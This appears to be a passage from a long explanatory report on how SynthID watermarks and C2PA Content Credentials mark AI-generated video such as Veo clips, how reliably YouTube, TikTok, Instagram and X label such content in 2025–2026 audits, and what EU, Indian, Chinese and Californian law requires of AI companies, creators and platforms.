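
The payload was more fragile than the watermark. Under severe alterations, the decoder read 98.07% of the bits correctly, an average of two to three errors in 136 bits. Under severe combinations of alterations, it read 89.46% correctly, or about 14 errors. The test used no error correction, so a company could improve these results by storing the same information more than once. Even so, a detector may recognise a heavily edited image as marked without being able to read its message.

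These are strong results, but Google's own researchers chose the alterations and ran the comparison. They had also trained SynthID to withstand a wide range of alterations, while they used the rival models as released. SynthID-O isn't the version Google uses in its products, so its scores are only an indirect guide to the watermark in a Veo clip.

### What this means for video and sound

The detection rates apply only to images. Gowal and colleagues report none for video or audio. According to PPC Land, SynthID watermarks video frame by frame and puts a separate watermark in the sound wave. Google gives no detection rates on its verification help page, where it says only that the watermark will "usually" survive resizing, recolouring and compression.

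Compression makes video a different test for a watermark than still images. A codec, the program that compresses a video, saves space by storing many frames mainly as changes from other frames and by discarding fine detail. A faint watermark could disappear with that detail. *COVER* (2026), a paper on another video watermark, describes compression as the one step almost every real video must go through. Researchers tested that watermark by compressing 500 videos with four families of codec at 12 strengths. A similar test of SynthID would be much more informative about Shorts than the results for still images.

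A clip also gives the detector 192 frames to check, and the watermark may survive in some even if compression destroys it in others. But flagging a video whenever one frame looks marked would produce too many false positives. If the false positive rate were 0.1% per frame and errors in different frames were independent, the detector would wrongly flag about 17% of unmarked eight-second clips. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the true figure would differ, but the detector still needs a stricter threshold or a way to combine evidence from many frames.

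### What Content Credentials record

Content Credentials follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. A program that supports the standard writes a record of how it made or changed a file and calculates a digital fingerprint of the content. The company behind the program then signs both with a secret key. Other software can use the matching public key to confirm who signed the record and whether anyone has changed the content since.

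If the potter from the earlier example generates a clip with one program and shortens it with another, each program can add a signed entry, and a viewer may then see the names of two companies. If the second program changes the clip without updating the record, the fingerprint no longer matches and the credentials become invalid.

The signature makes changes detectable, but it can't keep the record attached to the file. A service that compresses an upload usually creates a new file, which has no credentials unless the service copies the record across. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, resizing, file format changes and screenshots among the ways credentials can get lost or broken. Most people who lose them this way aren't trying to hide anything.

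A valid record is only as complete as the information the signer put in it. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a record can document a file's history without establishing that the event in the picture happened. *Rethinking Visual Provenance* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that a company may sign a file that it only converted from another format. The name on the credentials therefore doesn't necessarily identify the content's creator.

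It is uncertain whether Veo clips had Content Credentials when the vertical format arrived in January 2026. *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* announced them in November 2025 for images from Nano Banana Pro, Google's image generator, and said Google would extend them to more products in the following months. That doesn't establish that Veo had them by January, so SynthID is the safer signal to look for in a clip from that time.

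### How the two methods compare

Jia and colleagues propose a measure of how well a signal survives, which they call durability:

D = Pr[ V(T(x)) = 1 | V(x) = 1 ]

V(x) = 1 means that a checker can find the signal in file x, and T is the set of changes the file undergoes on its way to the viewer. Durability, D, is the probability that the checker can still find the signal after those changes, given that it could at the start. For Content Credentials, D is zero on a service that discards all metadata and close to one when someone copies the original file to a memory stick.

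The same method can therefore work well on one route and badly on another. SynthID-O's 99.72% comes from a fixed list of alterations to images, so it doesn't measure how well the watermark survives when someone downloads a Veo clip from Shorts, edits it and posts it on TikTok. To measure that, researchers would have to send marked clips through those services and check whether the watermark is still detectable.

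| | SynthID | Content Credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Location | In the pictures and sound | In metadata with the file, or sometimes stored separately online |
| Survival | Usually survives resizing, recolouring and compression | Lost if a service drops the metadata or someone takes a screenshot |
| Information | Whether the watermark is present and in which part; a short payload | Who signed the record, the editing history and whether AI was involved |
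| Content covered | Output from AI tools that use SynthID | Content from AI tools, cameras and editing programs that support the standard |
| Who can check | People with access to a detector from Google or a partner | Anyone with software that supports the standard |

The methods complement each other. If the potter sends her original file to a newspaper, its editors may be able to read the full history in the credentials. If they receive a screen recording instead, the credentials will be gone, but a detector may still find the watermark. People can also remove these signals deliberately, and the EBU, the European broadcasters' association, reports that some already offer tools for doing so.

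### Checking a clip in the Gemini app

Google added SynthID checks for images to the Gemini app in November 2025 and for videos in December. Users upload a file and ask whether Google AI made it. Both checks were available in every country and language the app supports, so people in the EU could check clips even though they couldn't make them in Shorts.

Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* sets out the limits:

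| | Video | Audio | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest file | 100 MB | 100 MB | 100 MB |
| Longest file | Under 90 seconds | Under 1 hour | – |
| Checks in any 24 hours | About 10, up to 5 minutes in total | About 10, up to 3 hours in total | About 10 |

Someone checking eight-second Veo clips would reach the ten-file limit first, since ten clips total only 80 seconds. The five-minute limit allows only three videos of almost 90 seconds each. The quota is enough for a curious viewer but too small for a newsroom that checks clips all day.

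Users must sign in and upload one file at a time. Google's instructions cover files from a device, Google Photos or Google Drive, and don't mention YouTube links. A viewer suspicious of a Short may therefore need to get a copy first, and a screen recording would lose any Content Credentials.

Gemini checks the pictures and sound separately and reports where it found the watermark. In Google's example, it finds SynthID in the audio between 10 and 20 seconds but none in the pictures. So if the potter replaces the sound of a Veo clip with a recording of her own voice, Gemini should find the watermark only in the pictures. Google warns that a positive result for a segment doesn't mean the watermark is present throughout it, so the times are approximate.

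Gemini also uses "its own reasoning" to put the result in context. An explicit statement about SynthID in the answer is much stronger evidence than a general remark that a video looks real or artificial.

In May 2026, Google (2026) announced that it was adding checks for Content Credentials across its products and bringing both kinds of check to Google Search and Chrome. In Gemini, these checks came first to the website and the Android app, with the iPhone app to follow. They show how a file was made and edited, and whether AI was used. A line such as "Info by Google LLC" identifies the company that signed the information.

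Gemini may also report that the credentials are invalid, which doesn't prove the clip is fake. Someone may have edited the file with a program that didn't update the credentials, or the program that made the file may have had a bug. Gemini accepts only credentials that use version 2.2 or later of the C2PA standard and come from products on the C2PA's official list. It can't read credentials stored separately online. YouTube accepts version 2.1 for its AI label, so a file with version 2.1 credentials could get a label on YouTube and an error message in Gemini.

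### What a missing watermark means

Google overstates what a negative SynthID result means. Its help page tells users that if Gemini doesn't detect SynthID, the image or video "wasn't created or edited by Google AI". Further down the same page, Google acknowledges that Gemini may fail to detect the watermark after many alterations, and that small edits and very simple pictures may not carry a detectable one.

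A negative result is weaker evidence when editing has made the watermark harder to detect. If a viewer thinks there is an even chance that a clip came from Google's AI, and the detector finds 99.7% of watermarks in files like this one with a false positive rate of 0.1%, a negative result reduces that chance to about 0.3%. If heavy editing has cut the detection rate to 60%, the chance is still about 29%. The 60% is only an illustration, and a viewer who finds a blurry, cropped copy on social media can't know the actual detection rate for files like it.

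Even a perfect detector for Google's watermark couldn't show that a video is real, because another company's AI might have made it. Gao and colleagues make the same point about watermarks in general. OpenAI is more careful than Google in its checking tool, which gives no definite answer when it finds neither a watermark nor credentials.

A positive result is much stronger evidence. With the same 50% starting chance and false positive rate, a clip with a detected watermark has about a 0.1% chance of not having come from Google's AI. But Google says its AI may have made or edited only part of a watermarked file, so the rest may be genuine footage, as with YouTube's label.

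From a positive result, viewers can conclude that Google's AI very probably made or changed something in the file. A negative result means only that Gemini found no trace of Google's AI. To decide whether a video is genuine, viewers need other evidence, such as the original file, an account from the person who filmed it or footage of the same event from another angle.

### Which other companies use SynthID

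SynthID became more useful in 2026 as other companies adopted it. In May 2025, Google announced in *SynthID Detector* that the chipmaker NVIDIA, an early partner, was using it to mark videos from its Cosmos model. A year later, InfoQ (2026) reported that OpenAI, the South Korean internet company Kakao and the voice generation company ElevenLabs had also adopted it.

OpenAI's decision to adopt SynthID was the most significant because OpenAI competes directly with Google. On 19 May 2026, it announced SynthID watermarks for images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its developer service. It had been adding Content Credentials to images since 2024, and said the watermark could preserve a signal when the metadata didn't survive. On 31 July, it extended SynthID to some of its audio, but neither announcement included video.

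Google's own use of the watermark has also grown quickly. PPC Land puts the total at more than 10 billion marked items in May 2025. By May 2026, Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos, and 60,000 years of audio, according to Tarre's *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (2026).

At first, users had to know which company's tool to try. Gemini and OpenAI's checker each detect only watermarks from their own company's AI, so a ChatGPT image uploaded to Gemini will get a negative result for SynthID even if it contains a SynthID watermark.

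Google opened its SynthID Detector to everyone on 7 October 2026. It had previously limited the tool to selected testers, including journalists. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) describes the detector as a standalone service for content from Google and its partners. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao among those partners and says Apple will follow "soon".

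The detector checks images, video and audio, and can highlight the parts that contain a watermark. But users must sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. Simons (2026) criticised this requirement in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* because it shuts out people without an account from one of those companies. Google confirmed that there was no other way to access the detector.

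Businesses can also build detection into their own systems. InfoQ describes a Google service that looks for AI content from Google and other popular models. A company could use it to sort posts or check insurance claims for fraud. The service accepts only still images, so a video platform would have to extract frames from each clip and couldn't use it to check the sound.

The shared detector may not be able to read ElevenLabs' watermarks. ElevenLabs was among the SynthID adopters in May, but neither Google DeepMind nor Simons named it in October among the companies whose watermarks the detector can read. Google DeepMind's list may be incomplete, since the names follow the word "including". Until Google clarifies this, a negative result for a voice recording doesn't rule out ElevenLabs. It also doesn't rule out the many voice generators that don't use SynthID.

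## How reliably platforms label AI video, and what the law requires

Platforms label more AI video than they did in 2025, but still miss a large share. In September 2026, researchers uploaded eight AI-generated videos to YouTube, which labelled five. EU law now requires Google to mark the clips its tools make so that software can recognise them as AI-generated, and requires businesses that publish deceptively realistic clips to tell viewers they are AI-generated. It puts less direct pressure on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram, although viewers mostly depend on those platforms to show the label.

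### Two audits before YouTube's May 2026 change

Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, ran the first broad test of how platforms label AI content in October 2025. Over three weeks, it published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest, the best at labelling images, correctly labelled 55%.

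Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools. TikTok labelled videos from its in-app tool but no other AI videos, so any Google clip in the test appeared there without a label. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings, and Google did not respond to Indicator's questions.

In March 2026, Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved.

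| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) |

Many of the misses occurred because the AI company recorded the use of AI in one kind of metadata and the platform checked for another. In its account of the audit, the International Press Telecommunications Council, which maintains a widely used metadata standard for photos, said that Meta put the information in an ordinary metadata field, while Google and OpenAI put it in Content Credentials, the signed record described earlier. LinkedIn read only the credentials, so it recognised everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta.

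Instagram seemed to do the reverse. It recognised some images from Meta, its parent company, but apparently didn't read Content Credentials, so it would have missed Google's clips unless it could identify them another way. Pinterest checked both places but could read only OpenAI's credentials, because Google used a more complex version of the standard.

YouTube labelled all the OpenAI items and missed at least some of Meta's. The overall figures allow a rough estimate for Google's own items. LinkedIn labelled 67% of the items without recognising any from Meta, which suggests that about a third of the items came from each of the three companies' tools. If the mix was the same on YouTube, and YouTube missed all of Meta's items, it must have labelled about half of Google's to reach 50% overall. The true share may be higher or lower, because the mix on YouTube could have been different.

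Indicator found that the device used for the upload also affected labeling. A platform that reads the metadata won't necessarily add a label. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator in 2025 that platforms sometimes use Content Credentials internally without showing the information to users.

### Upload tests in September 2026

In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) tested four platforms on 21 September. They used ten popular AI tools to make 17 vertical, photorealistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, uploaded them from an empty account, and checked for automatic labels after 24 hours. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%). YouTube introduced its own detection system in May 2026, after both audits.

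| Platform | Videos labelled | Images labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 6 of 8 | 8 of 9 |
| TikTok | 6 of 8 | 4 of 9 |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | Not tested |
| X | 3 of 8 | 4 of 9 |

All four platforms labelled the video from Gemini. This is a clear improvement for Google clips on TikTok and Instagram, but only one clip was tested. Google had given it Content Credentials, a SynthID watermark and a visible watermark, and the researchers left all three in place. The clip probably came from Gemini Omni, which had replaced Veo in the Gemini app by then.

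YouTube did not label the videos from Grok, Kling and OpenAI's Sora 2, although the Grok and OpenAI files had valid Content Credentials. The OpenAI result is surprising because YouTube had labelled every OpenAI item in March. YouTube did label a video from Luma in which the researchers had found a visible watermark but no machine-readable signal. Its new system may therefore detect some AI clips without metadata, though one example can't show how often.

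The researchers then downloaded their posts to see which signals remained. The platforms had removed most of the metadata, but Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still detect their own companies' signals. This supports Google's claim that SynthID usually survives ordinary processing, though the test covered only a few files, and nobody had tried to disguise them. TikTok also added its own Content Credentials to files it had labelled, which could help the next platform recognise them. YouTube added them only to some files.

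### Labels on videos already in people's feeds

Fresh files are a relatively easy test for platforms, because real users may edit a clip, record it from a screen or deliberately remove its metadata before posting it. Rijsbosch and colleagues therefore also examined posts already in circulation. In late August 2026, they used new accounts to search for the same 20 keywords on each platform and collected 10,722 image and video posts. Fifteen keywords covered subjects where a fake could do serious harm, such as "war", "police" and "migrants". The other five were about AI, such as "deepfake". They reported results by platform, not by country.

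| Platform | All posts with an AI label | Risk keywords | AI keywords | Labels visible without opening the description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 34% | 19% | 74% | 60% |
| TikTok | 21% | 11% | 50% | 100% |
| YouTube | 12% | 5% | 33% | 82% |
| X | 5% | 1% | 18% | 100% |

The first three columns include genuine footage as well as AI content, so YouTube's 12% doesn't mean it missed 88% of AI videos. YouTube's search results may have contained fewer AI videos than Instagram's.

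To estimate how many AI posts the platforms missed, the researchers examined a random sample of 500 posts, 125 from each platform. At least two researchers judged each post independently, then discussed any disagreements. They first looked for visible signs that someone had generated or manipulated the content. They then decided whether it was a deepfake under the European Commission's criteria, which require that it look like a genuine recording of something that exists or plausibly could, and that viewers be likely to take it for real.

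They identified 177 posts as generated or manipulated, including 75 deepfakes. Of the 43 deepfakes they found through the risk keywords, only 14 (33%) had a platform label. With so few posts, the labeling rate for similar deepfakes could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 47%, and there are too few per platform to rank the platforms. The missing labels matter because the deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views.

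The true share of unlabelled fakes may be higher. The researchers counted a post as AI only when they saw clear signs, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. They saw no clear signs in five posts that platforms had labelled as AI.

The researchers found a visible mark in the picture itself in 31 of the 141 posts they classed as AI-generated or 3D-rendered. In 14 of those 31, the only mark was a small Gemini symbol in the bottom right corner, which many viewers would not recognise as a notice about AI.

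Counting these marks as well as platform labels, 58% of the AI and 3D-rendered posts in the sample gave viewers some indication of their origin. Earlier studies usually found labels on no more than half of AI posts. On YouTube, the share of posts with labels rose sharply among videos uploaded from July onwards. YouTube's new detection system may be the reason, but people may also have uploaded more AI videos or declared them more often.

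### Labelling rules on TikTok and Instagram

A creator who posts a Veo clip on several platforms has to follow different rules on each. In August 2026, TikTok required creators to disclose realistic AI content, but they could use a caption, watermark or sticker instead of TikTok's own label. Unlike YouTube's "AI" overlay, TikTok's labels show whether the creator disclosed the AI content or TikTok detected it.

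*TikTok AI disclosure policy* (Rodrigue, 2026) reports that TikTok has labelled more than one billion videos as AI-generated. That figure doesn't show how much AI video goes unlabelled.

Instagram's August rules required creators to label photorealistic video and realistic sound, but not still images. Instagram placed some of its automatic notices only in the post's description. On 2 December, it announced stricter enforcement. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* that creators who don't label realistic AI images and videos will no longer appear in Instagram's recommendations.

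This gives creators a strong reason to be honest, since recommendations bring in viewers who don't already follow them. It also makes mistakes more harmful. YouTube usually lets creators remove a mistaken label themselves, but on Instagram, a creator whose real footage is mistaken for AI could lose much of their audience while waiting for a review.

### How labels affect viewers

A label can help only if people notice it. Of the labels that Rijsbosch and colleagues found on Instagram, 40% were visible only in the description, compared with 18% on YouTube.

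Rijsbosch and colleagues also cite several experiments which found that visible labels help viewers recognise AI content and can help counter misinformation. Users generally like labels and would prefer them on all AI content.

A video can influence people even when they know it is fake. In experiments by Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), people watched a deepfake of someone appearing to confess to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt, even after a warning that the video was fake. A two-letter label on a Short is much less explicit than that warning, so it seems unlikely to work better.

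In some studies, labels also made viewers more likely to believe misleading AI content that had no label, presumably because they took the missing label as a sign that the video was real. If platforms label only a third of deepfakes on sensitive subjects, viewers who rely on the labels could be more easily fooled by the other two-thirds.

Labels can also hurt honest creators. They sometimes made people doubt true claims illustrated with AI, and some studies found that people engaged less with labelled posts. A museum that uses Veo to show how a Roman street looked might therefore lose trust and viewers by disclosing it, even if historians had checked every detail.

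A label such as "AI" describes how someone made a video, but viewers may read it as a warning that the content is false. Researchers have tested labels that warn of misleading content instead, but to use them a platform would have to judge whether each video is misleading, which is much harder than detecting AI. The experiments used various kinds of media and labels, so it is uncertain how much labels would affect viewers of YouTube Shorts.

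### What EU law requires of AI companies and creators

The EU's main rules on AI labels are in Article 50 of the AI Act. They set separate duties for providers (companies that offer an AI system under their own name) and deployers (people and organisations that use one professionally). Google is the provider of Veo, and a business that uses Veo to make an advert is a deployer.

A provider must mark AI-generated content in a way that software can read. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) add that providers must make a detector for the mark available to people who may come across the content, and that it must give results people can understand.

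Google's SynthID watermark and public detector appear to serve this purpose, but the Commission wants detection to work across companies, and ideally on a person's own device. Google's detector covers only some companies' watermarks and requires users to sign in. Until common standards exist, the Commission allows providers to use their own watermark detectors if these work with other companies' detectors. It is therefore uncertain whether Google's current arrangement is sufficient.

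A deployer must tell viewers that a deepfake is AI-generated no later than when they first see it. An invisible watermark doesn't fulfil this duty, because viewers can't see it without a tool. A notice that people can easily overlook, such as one hidden under layers of menus, doesn't fulfil it either. In January 2026, most YouTube notices were in the collapsed description, which by that standard would probably not be enough for a deepfake.

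The Commission defines deepfakes broadly. A realistic video of an invented person can count, even if the creator doesn't intend to deceive anyone, but a video of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower doesn't. For obviously artistic, satirical or fictional works, deployers can disclose the use of AI in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

Private individuals are exempt from the duty to disclose. The Commission's examples of exempt use include deepfakes that people make in a personal capacity and share on social media. Anyone who regularly earns money from the activity is acting professionally and must disclose. As Rijsbosch and colleagues point out, the exemption could cover a large share of social media users, so the labelling of much of what appears in a feed may depend on the platforms' own rules.

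The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### When the EU rules took effect

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the EU gave providers of AI systems already on the market by then until 2 December to start marking their output. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists the December deadline among the milestones after lawmakers amended the Act in May. Google released Veo 3.1 in 2025, so its legal duty to mark Veo clips began only this month, although it had long been adding SynthID voluntarily.

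Deployers got no extra time, but according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, they don't have to label content generated before 2 August. A business that made a Veo advert in January 2026 can therefore leave it as it is under the AI Act, although YouTube's own rules still apply.

Breaking these rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Authorities can take the size of small businesses into account. National regulators handle most enforcement, while the EU's AI Office supervises AI systems built into the largest platforms.

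A harmful clip can be illegal even if it is labelled. On 2 December, the EU also banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover.

### What EU law requires of platforms

Under the AI Act, a platform that only hosts other people's AI videos is not a deployer, so it has no duty to label them. The Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels, but in the upload tests, platforms often removed the metadata.

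Platforms' main obligations come from the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services. Its strictest rules apply to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, including YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. These platforms must assess and reduce risks, including those to elections, public security and fundamental rights. The DSA lists prominent labels on deceptively realistic media as one way to reduce these risks.

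A platform may choose other suitable measures, so failing to label one deepfake doesn't automatically break the law. But in its 2024 guidelines on elections, the Commission recommended that large platforms clearly label deepfakes and keep the label when users reshare them. The DSA's description also covers fakes made without AI, for example with conventional visual effects, so it is broader than YouTube's disclosure rule, which has covered only AI since May 2026.

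The DSA also requires platforms to enforce their own terms. YouTube's terms require creators to disclose realistic AI content, so it has to apply that rule even to private individuals whom the AI Act exempts.

Outsiders struggle to check how reliably platforms label AI video. Large platforms must report their moderation decisions to a public EU database. Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, examined 153 million reports that platforms had filed under "synthetic media" by April 2026. About 130 million were for removing content, 19 million for making it less visible, and only 1.4 million, less than 1%, for labeling it.

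Sekwenz cautions that these numbers reflect what platforms choose to report and can't establish how often they use labels elsewhere. The numbers therefore don't show that platforms remove AI content far more often than they label it. Almost all the reports came from Facebook and Instagram. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that YouTube and TikTok didn't seem to use the category, so the database gives no useful figure for AI labels on Shorts.

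### India, China and California

India and China put more direct duties on platforms than the EU does. India's amended IT rules took effect on 20 February 2026, about a month after Google added the Ingredients to Video feature to YouTube Create there. They require companies that offer tools for making realistic synthetic media to label the results prominently and, where technically feasible, add permanent metadata. Large social media platforms must also ask users whether an upload is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answer, and label synthetic uploads.

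China's labelling measures have applied since 1 September 2025. They require visible labels on AI content that could confuse or mislead the public, and hidden labels in the file's metadata. Platforms must check uploads for the hidden label. If that label is missing but the user declares the content AI-generated, or the platform detects traces of AI generation, the platform must tell viewers it may be AI-generated. The Chinese model Kling added an "AIGC" metadata tag to the files in the September upload test. TikTok labelled the Kling video, but YouTube, Instagram and X did not.

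California postponed the start of its AI Transparency Act from 1 January to 2 August 2026. The law requires AI companies with more than one million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their tools generate, give users the option of a visible one, and offer a free detection tool.

Under the version of the law that California passed in October 2025, large platforms will have new duties from 1 January 2027. They must look for standard provenance data, such as Content Credentials, and show users any information it contains about the use of AI. Where technically feasible, they must also avoid knowingly stripping that data from uploads. Several platforms will have to change their systems if they still process files as they did in the September test.

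### Who owes what for one Veo clip

Suppose the potter lives in Berlin and sells her mugs online. In December 2026, she uses a Google tool that still runs Veo 3.1 to turn a photo of a mug into a clip of the mug on a café table. She posts the clip on YouTube as an advert.

Google has to mark the clip and provide a way to detect the mark. The potter is acting professionally, so she must disclose the use of AI if the clip is a deepfake. The Commission's examples suggest that whether it is one depends mainly on how it shows the mug. An advert that shows a real product against an AI-generated background is not a deepfake, provided it doesn't mislead people about the product, but an AI-generated picture that makes the product look better than it is can be one.

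Veo makes this distinction difficult because it redraws the mug as well as the background. If the clip shows a smoother glaze or a differently shaped handle, it could mislead buyers about what they are ordering. The potter would be wise to disclose the use of AI even if she thinks the likeness is good, and YouTube's rule requires it.

The easiest way for a creator to disclose an AI-generated clip is to answer "Yes" to YouTube's question about AI. The Commission accepts that deployers can fulfil their disclosure duty with a platform's labelling tool if it produces a clear notice. That covers only the copy on YouTube, so a creator who also posts the clip on TikTok and Instagram has to disclose it again on each.

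If she made the clip for fun and sold nothing, she would have no duty under the AI Act, but Google would still have to mark it. The table compares these duties with those elsewhere.

| Place | Google, as maker of the tool | The person who posts the clip | The platform | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Mark the clip and provide a detector | Disclose a deepfake, if acting professionally | Reduce serious risks, with labels as one option, and enforce its own rules | Marking: 2 August 2026, or 2 December for older systems; disclosure: 2 August 2026; platform risks: August 2023 |
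| India | Label realistic clips and add metadata where feasible | Declare synthetic content on large platforms | Ask users, check their answers and show a label | 20 February 2026 |
| China, for services offered there | Add a hidden label, and a visible one where the clip could mislead | Declare AI content | Check for hidden labels and inform viewers | 1 September 2025 |
| California | Add a hidden disclosure, offer a visible one and provide a free detector | No duty under this law | Read and show provenance data, and avoid stripping it | AI companies: 2 August 2026; platforms: 1 January 2027 |
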